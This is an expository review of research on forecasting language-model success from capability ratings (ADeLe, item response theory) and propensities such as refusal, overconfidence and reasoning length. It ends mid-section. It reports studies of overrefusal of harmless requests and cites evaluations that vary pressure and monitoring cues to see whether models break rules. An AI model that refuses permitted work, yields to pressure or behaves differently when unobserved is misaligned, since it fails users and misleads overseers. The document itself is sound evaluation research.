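# Propensities and capabilities as predictors of whether language models succeed at tasks

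## How capability scores are used to predict success

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do, such as taking risks or answering when unsure. Both affect whether a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, will succeed at a task. Evaluators have mostly measured capabilities, and they can now use those measurements to predict success on single questions fairly well. The argument for measuring propensities as well is based on what these predictions leave out.

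A system can have the capability for a task and still fail it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that assigns staff to tasks to maximise productivity. The system can find the best assignment, and does so when the workers' age and gender play no part. When they do play a part, a bias makes its assignments unfair or inefficient. Better scheduling skill would not necessarily fix this.

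More of a capability never lowers a language model's chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. Improving at arithmetic does not make a model worse at adding up a bill. However, a model that answers every question regardless of what it knows will give false answers, and one that holds back whenever it has a doubt will fail to do work it could have done. Researchers disagree about exactly how to separate capabilities from propensities, but this difference is enough to understand how capability forecasts work.

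### Why a benchmark average forecasts single items poorly

The usual capability score is an average over a benchmark, a fixed set of items. An item is one question or task instance, which a grader scores as success or failure. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of the language model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school mathematics contest. Someone who has only this figure must forecast a 79.8% chance of success on every problem in the set, however easy or hard it is. The average is also a poor predictor of performance on other mathematical benchmarks.

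An average score depends on the mix of items as much as on the language model. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, which correctly answered 62% of nearly 3,800 items that chiefly require knowledge of the natural sciences. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times, the average would drop below 40%, even though the language model was the same. Real benchmarks also differ in their mix of items. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article on this research by one of the organisations behind it, the same language model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

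A forecast for a single item therefore needs at least two numbers, one for the language model and one for the item.

### The two-parameter logistic curve

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, has long had a formula that joins two such numbers. It comes from item response theory, which treats the chance of a correct answer as a function of the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In the version known as the two-parameter logistic curve, the chance of success is

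P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

P is the probability that the test taker succeeds on the item, and θ (theta) is the test taker's position on the capability scale. The two parameters in the name, a and b, both describe the item. The difficulty, b, is on the same scale as θ, so one can be subtracted from the other. The discrimination, a, is a positive number that sets how sharply the probability of success changes around b. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

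If a language model has θ = 2 and an item has b = 1 and a = 1, the difference between θ and b is 1, so the chance of success is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 0.73. A weaker model with θ = 1 would have a chance of exactly 0.5, because b is the capability level at which success and failure are equally likely. With θ = 3 the chance is 0.88, and with θ = 5 it is 0.98. A larger a makes the chance rise more steeply with θ around b. At a = 2, the model with θ = 2 has a chance of 0.88.

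P always rises as θ increases, because the slope of the curve is a × P × (1 − P) and all three factors are positive. This suits a skill, but it cannot describe a propensity that works best in moderation. If a were negative, the curve would only fall, so no choice of a and b produces a peak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore use a different curve for propensities, one that peaks inside a range.

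Item response theory has another drawback for evaluating AI. In its traditional form, it estimates θ, a and b together from many test takers' answers to the same items. In the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out that these estimates can all change when the group of test takers changes, and that the method can't predict results on items the group never attempted. The first problem matters little for human populations, which are stable enough, but new language models replace old ones quickly. Two statistical studies of language models' abilities, conducted a few months apart, found three underlying factors in one case and a single general factor in the other. Zhou and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the studies sampled different models.

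### ADeLe: from rated items to a forecast

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is designed to avoid both problems. It uses written scales to rate an item's difficulty from the item itself, and it estimates each language model's abilities from that model's results alone.

The method starts with eighteen scales of capability demand, meaning how much of a given capability an item requires. Eleven cover general skills such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to finish it, which can make an item harder without requiring more of any skill. Every scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", and comes with three example items per level. For example, a classic puzzle that asks where a girl will look for her marble after somebody has moved it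 without her seeing may rate 4 on modelling what other people believe and 0 on quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues assume that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item of level l, or one in a thousand at level 4. A separate nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then rates the items. Given one scale and one item, it reasons step by step and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. To check its ratings, five people who co-wrote the study rated a sample of 900 items, with three people rating each item, and discussed any disagreement of two levels or more. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. This shows that GPT-4o applies the scales much as people close to the project do, but it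 is weaker evidence about how outsiders would apply them.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. They had started with 21,996 items and removed those with doubtful answers or vague wording, as well as about 12% on which two automatic graders disagreed. They included only tasks with an objectively right answer, which is sensible for measuring capability but probably excludes much of the open-ended work in which a system's tendencies would matter most.

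Next, the evaluator builds the language model's profile by running it on the whole battery and, for each scale, plotting its success rate at each demand level. Most items make several demands at once, so the plot for a given level includes only items whose other demands are no higher than that level. For instance, one medical item rates 2 for identifying relevant information and 5 for knowledge of applied sciences. The plot for identifying information excludes it, because a failure may well come from a lack of medical knowledge. The evaluator then fits a falling logistic curve to the remaining points. The language model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which the curve crosses a success rate of 0.5.

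This is the same kind of curve as before, except that the test taker stays fixed while the difficulty varies. Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for natural sciences, which means it has even odds of success on items of level 4.3, better odds on easier items and worse odds on harder ones. Filling the benchmark with copies of the hard items would not change that score. The capability profile consists of eighteen such scores.

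A system's ability profile already lets us roughly predict whether it will succeed on an item and explain why. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels below the item's demand.

ADeLe's preferred forecasting method is an assessor, a separate classifier trained to predict whether a language model will succeed on an item. The assessor is a random forest, which combines the outputs of a collection of decision trees into one probability. It takes the item's nineteen numbers as input and learns from items whose outcomes are already known, so it can forecast the result on a new item before the language model attempts it. Each language model has its own assessor, which takes about four seconds to fit on a laptop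 processor.

### How good the forecasts are

The main metric for an assessor is AUROC, the probability that the assessor ranks a random success above a random failure. Suppose an assessor gives chances of success of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three items that a language model solves, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two items that it fails. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher forecast in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. Ties count as half, so a benchmark average, which assigns every item the same chance, scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

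AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving all five would leave it unchanged, even though they would then be far too low. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also report calibration error, the average gap between the forecast chance of success and the share of items the language model solves.

A test on fifteen language models compared ADeLe with two assessors that work from the wording of the items. One represents each item by the average of its word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for word meanings. The other is a smaller Llama language model whose extra training for the purpose took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The table gives the average AUROC over the fifteen models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

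| Items to forecast | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Benchmarks absent from training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the nineteen demand ratings predict success as well as the Llama assessor, which takes far more compute, and their calibration error is lower (0.011 against 0.043). Their ranking is better only on unfamiliar material. The last row shows the out-of-distribution test, which uses benchmarks the assessor did not see in training and comes closest to what a user faces with a new kind of work. On this test, the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. The demand ratings do best, but with a score of 0.747, about one pair in four is still in the wrong order.

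The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the choice of scales. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues built a simpler forecast that needs no trained classifier. It applies the logistic function to the gap between ability and demand on each scale, then combines the results and a term for guessing into a kind of average. With ADeLe's scales, this reached an AUROC of 0.757 on the battery. With ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals, the same kind of formula reached at most 0.700.

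Microsoft says ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure matches the AUROC of its predictions for the two models on familiar tasks (0.882 and 0.870), so it is best read as a measure of how well ADeLe ranks tasks by likelihood of success, not as the share of predictions that were correct. For GPT-4o on unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC is 0.826.

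Forecasts lose the most accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks when the language model reasons at length before it answers. For OpenAI's o1, forecast accuracy drops from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the test battery, which has few items that the strongest models fail and few examples of many combinations of demands. They expect broader data to close most of the gap but have not yet tested this. The problem has probably grown since, because all fifteen language models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

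Success may also depend on properties that ADeLe has no scale for. Zhou and colleagues accept that dimensions other than theirs affect behaviour. They suggest adding propensities where safety or risk is at stake, and note that a higher score on such a scale need not be better, since the extremes of a personality trait are generally bad.

### Incremental prediction

Whether it is worthwhile to add a propensity to capability ratings depends on incremental prediction, which is how much the addition improves forecasts on unseen cases. A propensity may correlate with success and still not improve the forecasts if the capability ratings already contain the same information.

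Employers have faced the same question with job applicants. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter pooled 85 years of research on how well tests predict job performance. Tests of general mental ability correlated with performance at 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Tests of conscientiousness, a personality trait, correlated at 0.31. Together, the two correlated at 0.60, which is 0.09 higher than for ability tests alone.

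Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that these figures were too high. Employers hire mostly people with good scores, so scores vary less among employees and the correlations that researchers observe are weaker. Earlier work had overcorrected for this. The revised estimates are 0.31 for mental ability and 0.19 for conscientiousness. If the two scores are unrelated, their joint correlation is the square root of 0.31² + 0.19², or 0.36, so conscientiousness adds about 0.05. The gain has nearly halved, but it is still between a sixth and a fifth of the ability test's own correlation. Even with no overlap between the tests, conscientiousness adds much less (0.05) than its own correlation (0.19).

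Overlap between ratings increases the difference between how well some of them predict success alone and how much they add to the rest, as ADeLe shows. Zhou and colleagues trained one assessor on just three of the nineteen ratings: unusualness, time needed and unguessability. None of these measures a skill, but the assessor reached an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks. The other sixteen ratings reached 0.827, and all nineteen together reached 0.839, so the three ratings added 0.012.

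Adding information can make predictions worse. The assessor for o1 scored 0.737 on unfamiliar benchmarks when it used only the six most influential ratings, but 0.710 when it used all nineteen. A classifier with more inputs has more chances to pick up patterns that hold only in its training data, so a gain on familiar items is weak evidence of a gain on new ones.

A propensity score also has to improve on an assessor that may already account for part of the propensity's effect. The most influential of ADeLe's ratings measures how far an item requires a system to recognise the limits of its own knowledge. A language model that habitually answers beyond what it knows will presumably fail many items that rate high on this scale. Its assessor, which is trained only on that model's results, can learn this pattern without any measure of the habit.

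## What separates a propensity from a capability

A language model can give a wrong answer because it tends to answer even when it doesn't know, which looks like a propensity, or because it can't tell where its knowledge ends, which looks like a lack of capability. Two papers from 2026, which share one author, José Hernández-Orallo, propose ways to distinguish propensities from capabilities. Their definitions agree on the easy cases but differ on some hard ones.

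### Defining a propensity by its effect on success

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use "propensity" for any systematic tendency to produce a particular behaviour, such as stereotyping, flattering the user or seeking company. Unlike a capability, a propensity can make a model less likely to succeed when it is too strong as well as when it is too weak.

A single test item may penalize only one extreme of a propensity. One sample item tests ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond what one knows, whose opposite is withholding answers one could give. A journalist asks an economics analyst how an experimental biomedical technology will affect world markets, which is far outside the analyst's field. The right choice is to admit this and recommend other experts. According to the item's rating, on a scale from -3 (extreme withholding) to +3 (extreme overreach), systems from -3 to +2 will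 choose correctly and only those with the most extreme overreach will fail. Withholding is a mistake on other items, where the system does have the answer.

The peak therefore depends on which items are in the test. If a tester used only questions like the journalist's, success would fall as the tendency grew, and the tester could mistake caution for a capability. In another example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. The same problem arises here, because more manipulation would help the system, so this tendency behaves like a capability on persuasion tasks alone. It becomes excessive only if the grader also counts the harm to the person persuaded.

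### Defining a propensity by what changes the behaviour

The second definition comes from *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026), which treats both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, a philosophical term for stable properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. The standard example is fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though it is not breaking, because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough. To measure how fragile the glass is, one has to find out how much force breaks it, whereas anyone can see that an apple is red. Likewise, mathematical capability is what a system would do if it faced problems of varying difficulty, including problems nobody has given it.

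They write a disposition as

p(v | π, θ).

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as the glass breaking. π (pi) stands for the features of the situation that influence the behaviour, such as the force of the blow, and is unrelated to the number 3.14. θ stands for the hidden properties of the system that matter, such as what the glass is made of, so it can cover more than the single number it stands for in the two-parameter logistic curve. The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability of the behaviour given a situation and a system.

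To measure a disposition, the tester keeps the system fixed, varies the feature π and records how the probability changes. The tester needs evidence that π causes the change, but does not need to know the mechanism. We can find the force that shatters a glass without understanding its molecular structure, and the difficulty at which a language model starts to fail without examining its internals.

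Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, but they differ in π. A capability varies with the features of a situation that make a behaviour harder or easier to carry out, which Voudouris and colleagues call task demands. A propensity varies with incentives, which are the features that make the system more or less inclined to carry out the behaviour.

Their example of a capability is arithmetic. The behaviour v is a correct final answer to a problem with several steps. The tester picks features expected to make such problems hard, such as the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and then varies them systematically. The result is a function that describes how the chance of a correct answer changes with each feature. The tester can also summarise this function in one figure, such as the largest number of steps at which the system usually succeeds.

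Their example of a propensity is honesty under pressure. Here v is whether the system gives disallowed how-to advice. The tester varies how much moral justification the user gives for the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user's situation seems, and whether signs suggest that someone is monitoring the conversation. None of these changes the system's ability to write the advice.

This second example fits the definition of a propensity, but it doesn't really measure honesty. A system is being honest when it gives accurate instructions for something forbidden, and it would be lying if it claimed not to know them. The test would instead measure how easily users can pressure the system into breaking its rules. Voudouris and colleagues present it only as a toy illustration, but their paper is about avoiding mislabelled scores, so the example shows how easily that mistake is made.

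### How the two definitions fit together

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues base their definition on how success on a fixed item would change if the system had more or less of the tendency. Voudouris and colleagues instead base theirs on how a single system's behaviour changes with the situation, and that behaviour need not be a success or a failure.

The same tendency can therefore respond steadily to incentives and still produce the most success at a moderate level. For example, a system that decides whether to accept gambles will probably accept more often as the prize grows, which makes its attitude to risk a propensity on the incentive definition. Success peaks at a moderate level only once a grader has defined which gambles should be accepted. If success means accepting the gambles that pay off on average and declining the rest, timid systems will decline too many and reckless ones will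 accept too many, so the most successful systems will fall somewhere between them.

Voudouris and colleagues allow for such peaks but do not make them part of the definition. They write that propensities may be "bidirectional", since too much honesty can be as unsafe as too little, and that the curves for propensities may differ in shape from those for capabilities. The definition by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues is more convenient for forecasting success because success is already its outcome. A forecaster using the incentive definition would also have to know which behaviour each item rewards.

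### Why common tests do not measure dispositions

If capabilities and propensities are dispositions, measuring them means finding out how behaviour changes with the situation. Voudouris and colleagues argue that three common methods fail to do this.

They first criticize the benchmark average. They compare a hypothetical language model's score of 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, to the temperature of a cup of tea measured without any theory of heat. Someone dips eight makeshift indicators into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five react, so the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but a different set of indicators would give a different number for the same tea. They also cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that nearly half are meant to measure something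 with a disputed or missing definition.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, covers a small set of situations that people chose because they expected the system to fail. A successful attack shows that the behaviour is possible, but not whether it would also occur across many ordinary situations. Some safety studies instead give people an AI system and measure how much it helps them with a dangerous task, such as hacking a computer. The result depends heavily on the people's skills and motivation, so it is unclear whether the study has measured the system's disposition or theirs.

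The third target is traditional item response theory, which is purely data-driven. A high difficulty means only that many systems failed the item. Two items with the same difficulty may require entirely different skills, and knowing an item's difficulty doesn't show how to write another that is equally hard. Voudouris and colleagues do not object to the formulas. Psychologists who study working memory use similar ones, but they can predict from theory which tasks will be harder. For example, people should find it harder to recall a list in order if the distractions between its items are the same items in a different order.

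These arguments are convincing about what the scores mean, but less convincing about whether the scores are useful. A benchmark average can still rank systems, and a red team can find a flaw that the developer needs to fix. Voudouris and colleagues accept that such results help with narrow engineering tasks. Their main practical concern is extrapolating to tasks that no human can grade or that are too dangerous to test. ADeLe's results give them some support on a smaller scale, since its demand ratings kept more of their accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks than methods based on an item's wording did.

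### How far rubrics solve the problem

Voudouris and colleagues require testers to define the relevant features of a task in advance, without looking at how systems perform on it, because otherwise "difficult" would only mean "whatever the system fails". Rubrics, which are written rating scales like ADeLe's, meet this requirement. Voudouris and colleagues accept expert ratings as a method and cite ADeLe with approval, though Hernández-Orallo is an author of both works.

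Rubrics provide weaker evidence about causes. Zhou and colleagues describe ADeLe's explanations as causal because they can be used to work out what should happen if a system's ability were higher or an item's demand lower. However, they took their items from existing benchmarks and did not rewrite them to change one demand at a time. Ratings on different scales are moderately correlated, so a failure attributed to one demand could be caused by a feature that tends to accompany it. They set aside items with higher demands on other scales, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

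A more direct method is to intervene on the task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of language models that also process images, defines capability in terms of a task's prerequisites, the smaller tasks on which it depends. The tester measures success with no help, with the correct results of the prerequisites supplied, and with false results supplied. If a model fails without help but succeeds with the correct results, it probably failed because of the prerequisites. The false results show how easily wrong information misleads the model. This method gives stronger evidence about causes than a rating does, but someone must first work out what each task depends on, whereas testers can apply a rubric to almost any item.

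Another limitation of propensity rubrics is that their ratings do not show how a system responds to incentives, although they are independent of performance, as Voudouris and colleagues require. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define their scales by how strongly a task "invites or permits" a tendency to influence the answer, which sounds like an incentive, but raters give the range of the tendency within which a system would still choose correctly. The incentive and the range are sometimes closely linked. One item offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. Raising the $515 would make the gamble more tempting, and a large enough increase would also make it the right choice. The journalist's question has no such quantity to adjust.

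### Three hard cases

In ADeLe, knowing the limits of one's knowledge is a capability with its own scale. Ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge, is a propensity, but it leads to many of the same mistakes as lacking that capability.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A language model knows the answers to 60 of them, and the other 40 have no answer. The model gets a point for each of the 60 it answers and each of the 40 it declines, so it scores 60 if it always answers and 40 if it always declines. If it can tell the two groups apart perfectly, its score rises from 40 to 100 as it becomes willing to answer 60 questions, then falls to 60 as it answers the rest. If it can't tell them apart at all, its average score rises steadily from 40 to 60 as it answers more. Willingness to answer therefore affects the score as a propensity does in the first case and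 as a capability does in the second.

The incentive definition suggests a way to separate the two. If a tester makes the limits of the model's knowledge harder to recognise, for instance by asking about an invented event that resembles a real one, a change in behaviour reflects a capability. If the tester instead keeps the question the same and has the user insist on an answer, a change reflects a propensity. The item about the economics analyst already removes much of the capability demand, because it states that the topic is outside the analyst's field.

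The ability to make a good plan is a capability on both definitions, but the habit of planning before acting is harder to classify. If planning uses up limited time or money, a system can plan too much as well as too little, so the habit is a propensity in the sense of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues. The habit looks like a capability if planning uses up neither, because more of it may then never hurt.

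Under the incentive definition, a habit of planning is a propensity if the system plans more when users reward care and less when they reward speed. Yet a sensible system also plans more when a task has more steps, and the number of steps is a demand of the task, not an incentive. Voudouris and colleagues do not claim that there are exactly two kinds of disposition, and they mention time to deliberate as a feature of the situation that may define another. The definitions disagree about a system that plans too much whatever the incentives. Its habit is a propensity if the test is whether an excess causes failure, but not if the test is whether incentives change it.

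Both definitions usually classify a model's refusal to do something it can do as a propensity. A model can refuse too many legitimate requests or too few harmful ones, and its willingness to refuse may depend on how the user justifies the request. The definitions conflict if the test contains only harmful requests. More refusal then always improves the score, so one definition classifies refusal as a capability, while the other still classifies it as a propensity because it varies with incentives.

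Refusal also depends on capability, since a system must be able to recognise a harmful request when the user disguises it. Refusal can also hide capability. If a system always refuses to describe how to make a dangerous chemical, we can't tell from its refusals whether it could. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing such a system on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They acknowledge that finding the shared structure is the main scientific challenge.

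The tester must also decide which system to measure. If a separate filter blocks the answer, the refusal is a property of the whole product, and the language model itself may still tend to answer. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to putting a glass in a protective box, which leaves the glass as fragile as before.

### "Propensities" in the EU Code of Practice

European regulation uses the term more loosely. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the few providers of the most advanced models and covers "systemic risks", the large-scale risks that these models pose.

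The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces an appendix that defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". The appendix gives ten examples, including discriminatory bias, a tendency to "hallucinate", lawlessness, "power-seeking" and lack of performance reliability. It lists long-horizon planning and the ability to recognise an evaluation separately, as capabilities.

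This definition includes neither incentives nor an ideal amount. Nearly all of its ten examples are faults, where less is better, and excessive caution is not one of the ten. Lack of reliability would not clearly count as a propensity under either research definition, since a system can be unreliable simply because its tasks are too hard.

The obligations in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) give propensities a smaller role than capabilities. Providers who sign must generally define tiers of systemic risk in terms of capabilities, and they "may additionally incorporate" propensities. Their evaluations must assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are features of its set-up, such as tool access. Before releasing a model, however, providers must submit a report that describes its propensities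 and how those of future versions may differ. A material change in propensities can also require a provider to review its safety framework early.

The Code does not prescribe a scale for propensities, and its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks and red-teaming, which Voudouris and colleagues criticise. It also defines "elicitation" as work to enhance a model's capabilities and propensities so that evaluators can measure the full range the model could attain. This makes sense for capabilities, because testers want to know the most a system can do. But a propensity that can cause failure by being too strong or too weak has two extremes, and neither shows how the system will normally behave.

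## Evidence that too much and too little both cost success

If a propensity can cause failure by being too strong or too weak, success should peak in between. We can check this against research on three tendencies: refusing requests, reasoning at length before answering, and answering when unsure. Models fail at both extremes of all three. But the peak does not always have the same cause, and the cause determines what kind of response curve a forecaster needs.

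### Refusing requests

Some safety benchmarks use harmful requests and count a refusal as a success, while others use harmless requests that look harmful and count an answer as a success. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 language models on eight benchmarks covering both kinds of request and truthfulness. They fitted the two-parameter logistic curve to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight values of θ, and compared these values across the 134 models with complete scores.

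HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations between -0.67 and -0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could account for many correlated scores. One dimension explains 47% of the variance between models, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. They call one of the three "refusal strictness", with the main harmful-request benchmarks at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. Truthfulness is almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01).

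The remaining dimension, "contextual harm", is less certain. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks graded by simple text matching, so it may partly reflect the grader. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also accept that they cannot clearly tell from their data whether there are two dimensions or three. The opposition between the two kinds of request already appears in the correlations, so it does not depend on the number of dimensions.

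These are comparisons between different models, which also differ in size and training. One of their experiments changed the behaviour of the same models with a system prompt that announced an evaluation and asked for maximum caution. This raised θ on HarmBench by a median of 1.69, which would raise the chance of success from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. However, the experiment was designed to test whether auditors could detect the change, not to measure how much the extra caution reduces success on harmless requests.

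### How two one-sided curves make a hill

On these benchmarks, refusing is always right for harmful requests and always wrong for harmless ones. No single item therefore has an intermediate level of strictness that works best, but the average score over both kinds of item can still be highest at an intermediate level.

Suppose a model with strictness θ succeeds with probability σ(θ + 1) on each harmful request and σ(1 − θ) on each harmless one. As θ increases, the model becomes more likely to succeed on harmful requests and less likely to succeed on harmless ones. The table shows both probabilities, along with the average success rate on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful and on one where 80% are.

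| Strictness θ | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Equal mix | 80/20 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

When harmful and harmless requests are equally common, average success peaks at θ = 0. When 80% of requests are harmful, it peaks at θ = 1.82, where the harmless curve falls four times as steeply as the harmful curve rises. Beyond that point the average falls only from 0.82 towards 0.80, so a very strict model scores almost as well as one at the peak. If more than about 88% of requests are harmful, there is no peak, and a stricter model always scores higher.

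Real benchmarks come close to this limit. *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 16 benchmarks by the American research institute Ai2, counts 250 harmless prompts among the 2,250 items of the safety benchmark WildJailbreak, so 89% of the items are harmful. Given the curves above, a developer who tuned a model on its average score across these items would have no reason to stop making it stricter.

The mix of items shifts the peak, and the peak's height also depends on the 1 in the two formulas. If we replace that 1 with c, the average for the equal mix at θ = 0 is σ(c). When c = 0, the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, and the average is 0.5 at every level of strictness. When c is negative, the model refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones, and the peak becomes a low point. So c measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, which is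 a capability.

A forecaster who knows whether an item contains a harmful or a harmless request needs only a rising logistic curve for harmful requests and a falling one for harmless requests. A peaked curve, with an ideal band (the range of a propensity within which a system is likely to succeed on an item), is needed only if a single item penalises both extremes. A request with a safe part and a dangerous part might do so, if the grader accepts only replies that help with the safe part and leave out the dangerous one. The analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not reveal such a peak because it used the two-parameter logistic curve, which has none.

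### Strict models and discerning models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) seems to contradict the larger study's strong correlations of -0.67 to -0.77. Across 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, it reports almost no correlation (-0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies harmfully with toxic ones. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.46 to 0.41, but that range still excludes the larger study's figures.

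Results from four of their models suggest why. The last two columns of the table give the values of θ and c that would produce each pair of failure rates under the curves σ(θ + c) and σ(c − θ). These values are calculations, not the paper's measurements.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful compliance | Strictness θ | Discernment c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
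| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | -2.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Llama and DeepSeek distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well but differ greatly in strictness, so each makes the mistakes that the other avoids. Qwen and Airavata are equally strict, but Airavata has higher rates of both failures because it distinguishes the requests less well. Greater strictness lowers one failure rate and raises the other, while a better ability to distinguish requests lowers both. In a group of models that varies in both respects, these effects can cancel out, leaving little correlation between the two failure rates. The correlation may also be weak because several of the 21 models almost never comply with harmful requests, so their harmful compliance rates barely vary.

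Training can apparently make models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones without making them less strict about the harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models whose safety training included both refusals and the reasons for them with models trained on the reasons alone. It reports that the reasons-only models refused fewer harmless requests, and that none of the added safety benchmarks showed a consistent rise in harmful compliance across four model families.

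Discernment also seems to draw on general ability. In Ai2's analysis of 100 models, all from March 2025 or earlier, success on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts was associated mainly with a "safety" dimension, while success on its harmless prompts was associated more with general reasoning. A model that refuses a harmless request may have misunderstood it, in which case an evaluator who records only excessive caution has misidentified the cause of the failure.

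### Reasoning length

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The chain's length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) varied this length in three small models on mathematics problems. They shortened the chain with a token limit. To lengthen it, they blocked the marker that the model uses to end its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", several times if necessary.

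In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other combinations of model and benchmark. This looks like the pattern a propensity should produce, but the models did not choose to write the long chains. They were kept from stopping, and a model may do badly in that unusual situation for reasons unrelated to any habit of thoroughness.

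Ghosal and colleagues offer such a reason themselves. They suggest that each "Wait" makes the model's answers more scattered. In their simplified account, answers are points on a line, spread around a typical answer at distance D from the best one. The average score is proportional to

(1/√V) × e^(−D²/2V),

where V adds the variance of the answers to the variance of the bell-shaped scoring curve. This expression peaks at V = D². If the typical answer is well off target, some scatter helps because it makes a lucky hit more likely, while too much scatter wastes most attempts. If the typical answer is already close, scatter only hurts. They sampled repeated answers from one of the models and found that the spread did grow with added reasoning, steeply at the longest lengths. Splitting the same number of tokens among several independent chains and taking a majority vote gave up to 22% higher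 accuracy than one long chain, so the tokens themselves are not what does the damage.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They collected 16 reasoning chains per question from each model, all of which the model had ended on its own. They cut every chain about every 256 tokens and, at each cut, had the model answer 16 times from the reasoning so far. This shows how accuracy changes along a single chain, with the question held fixed.

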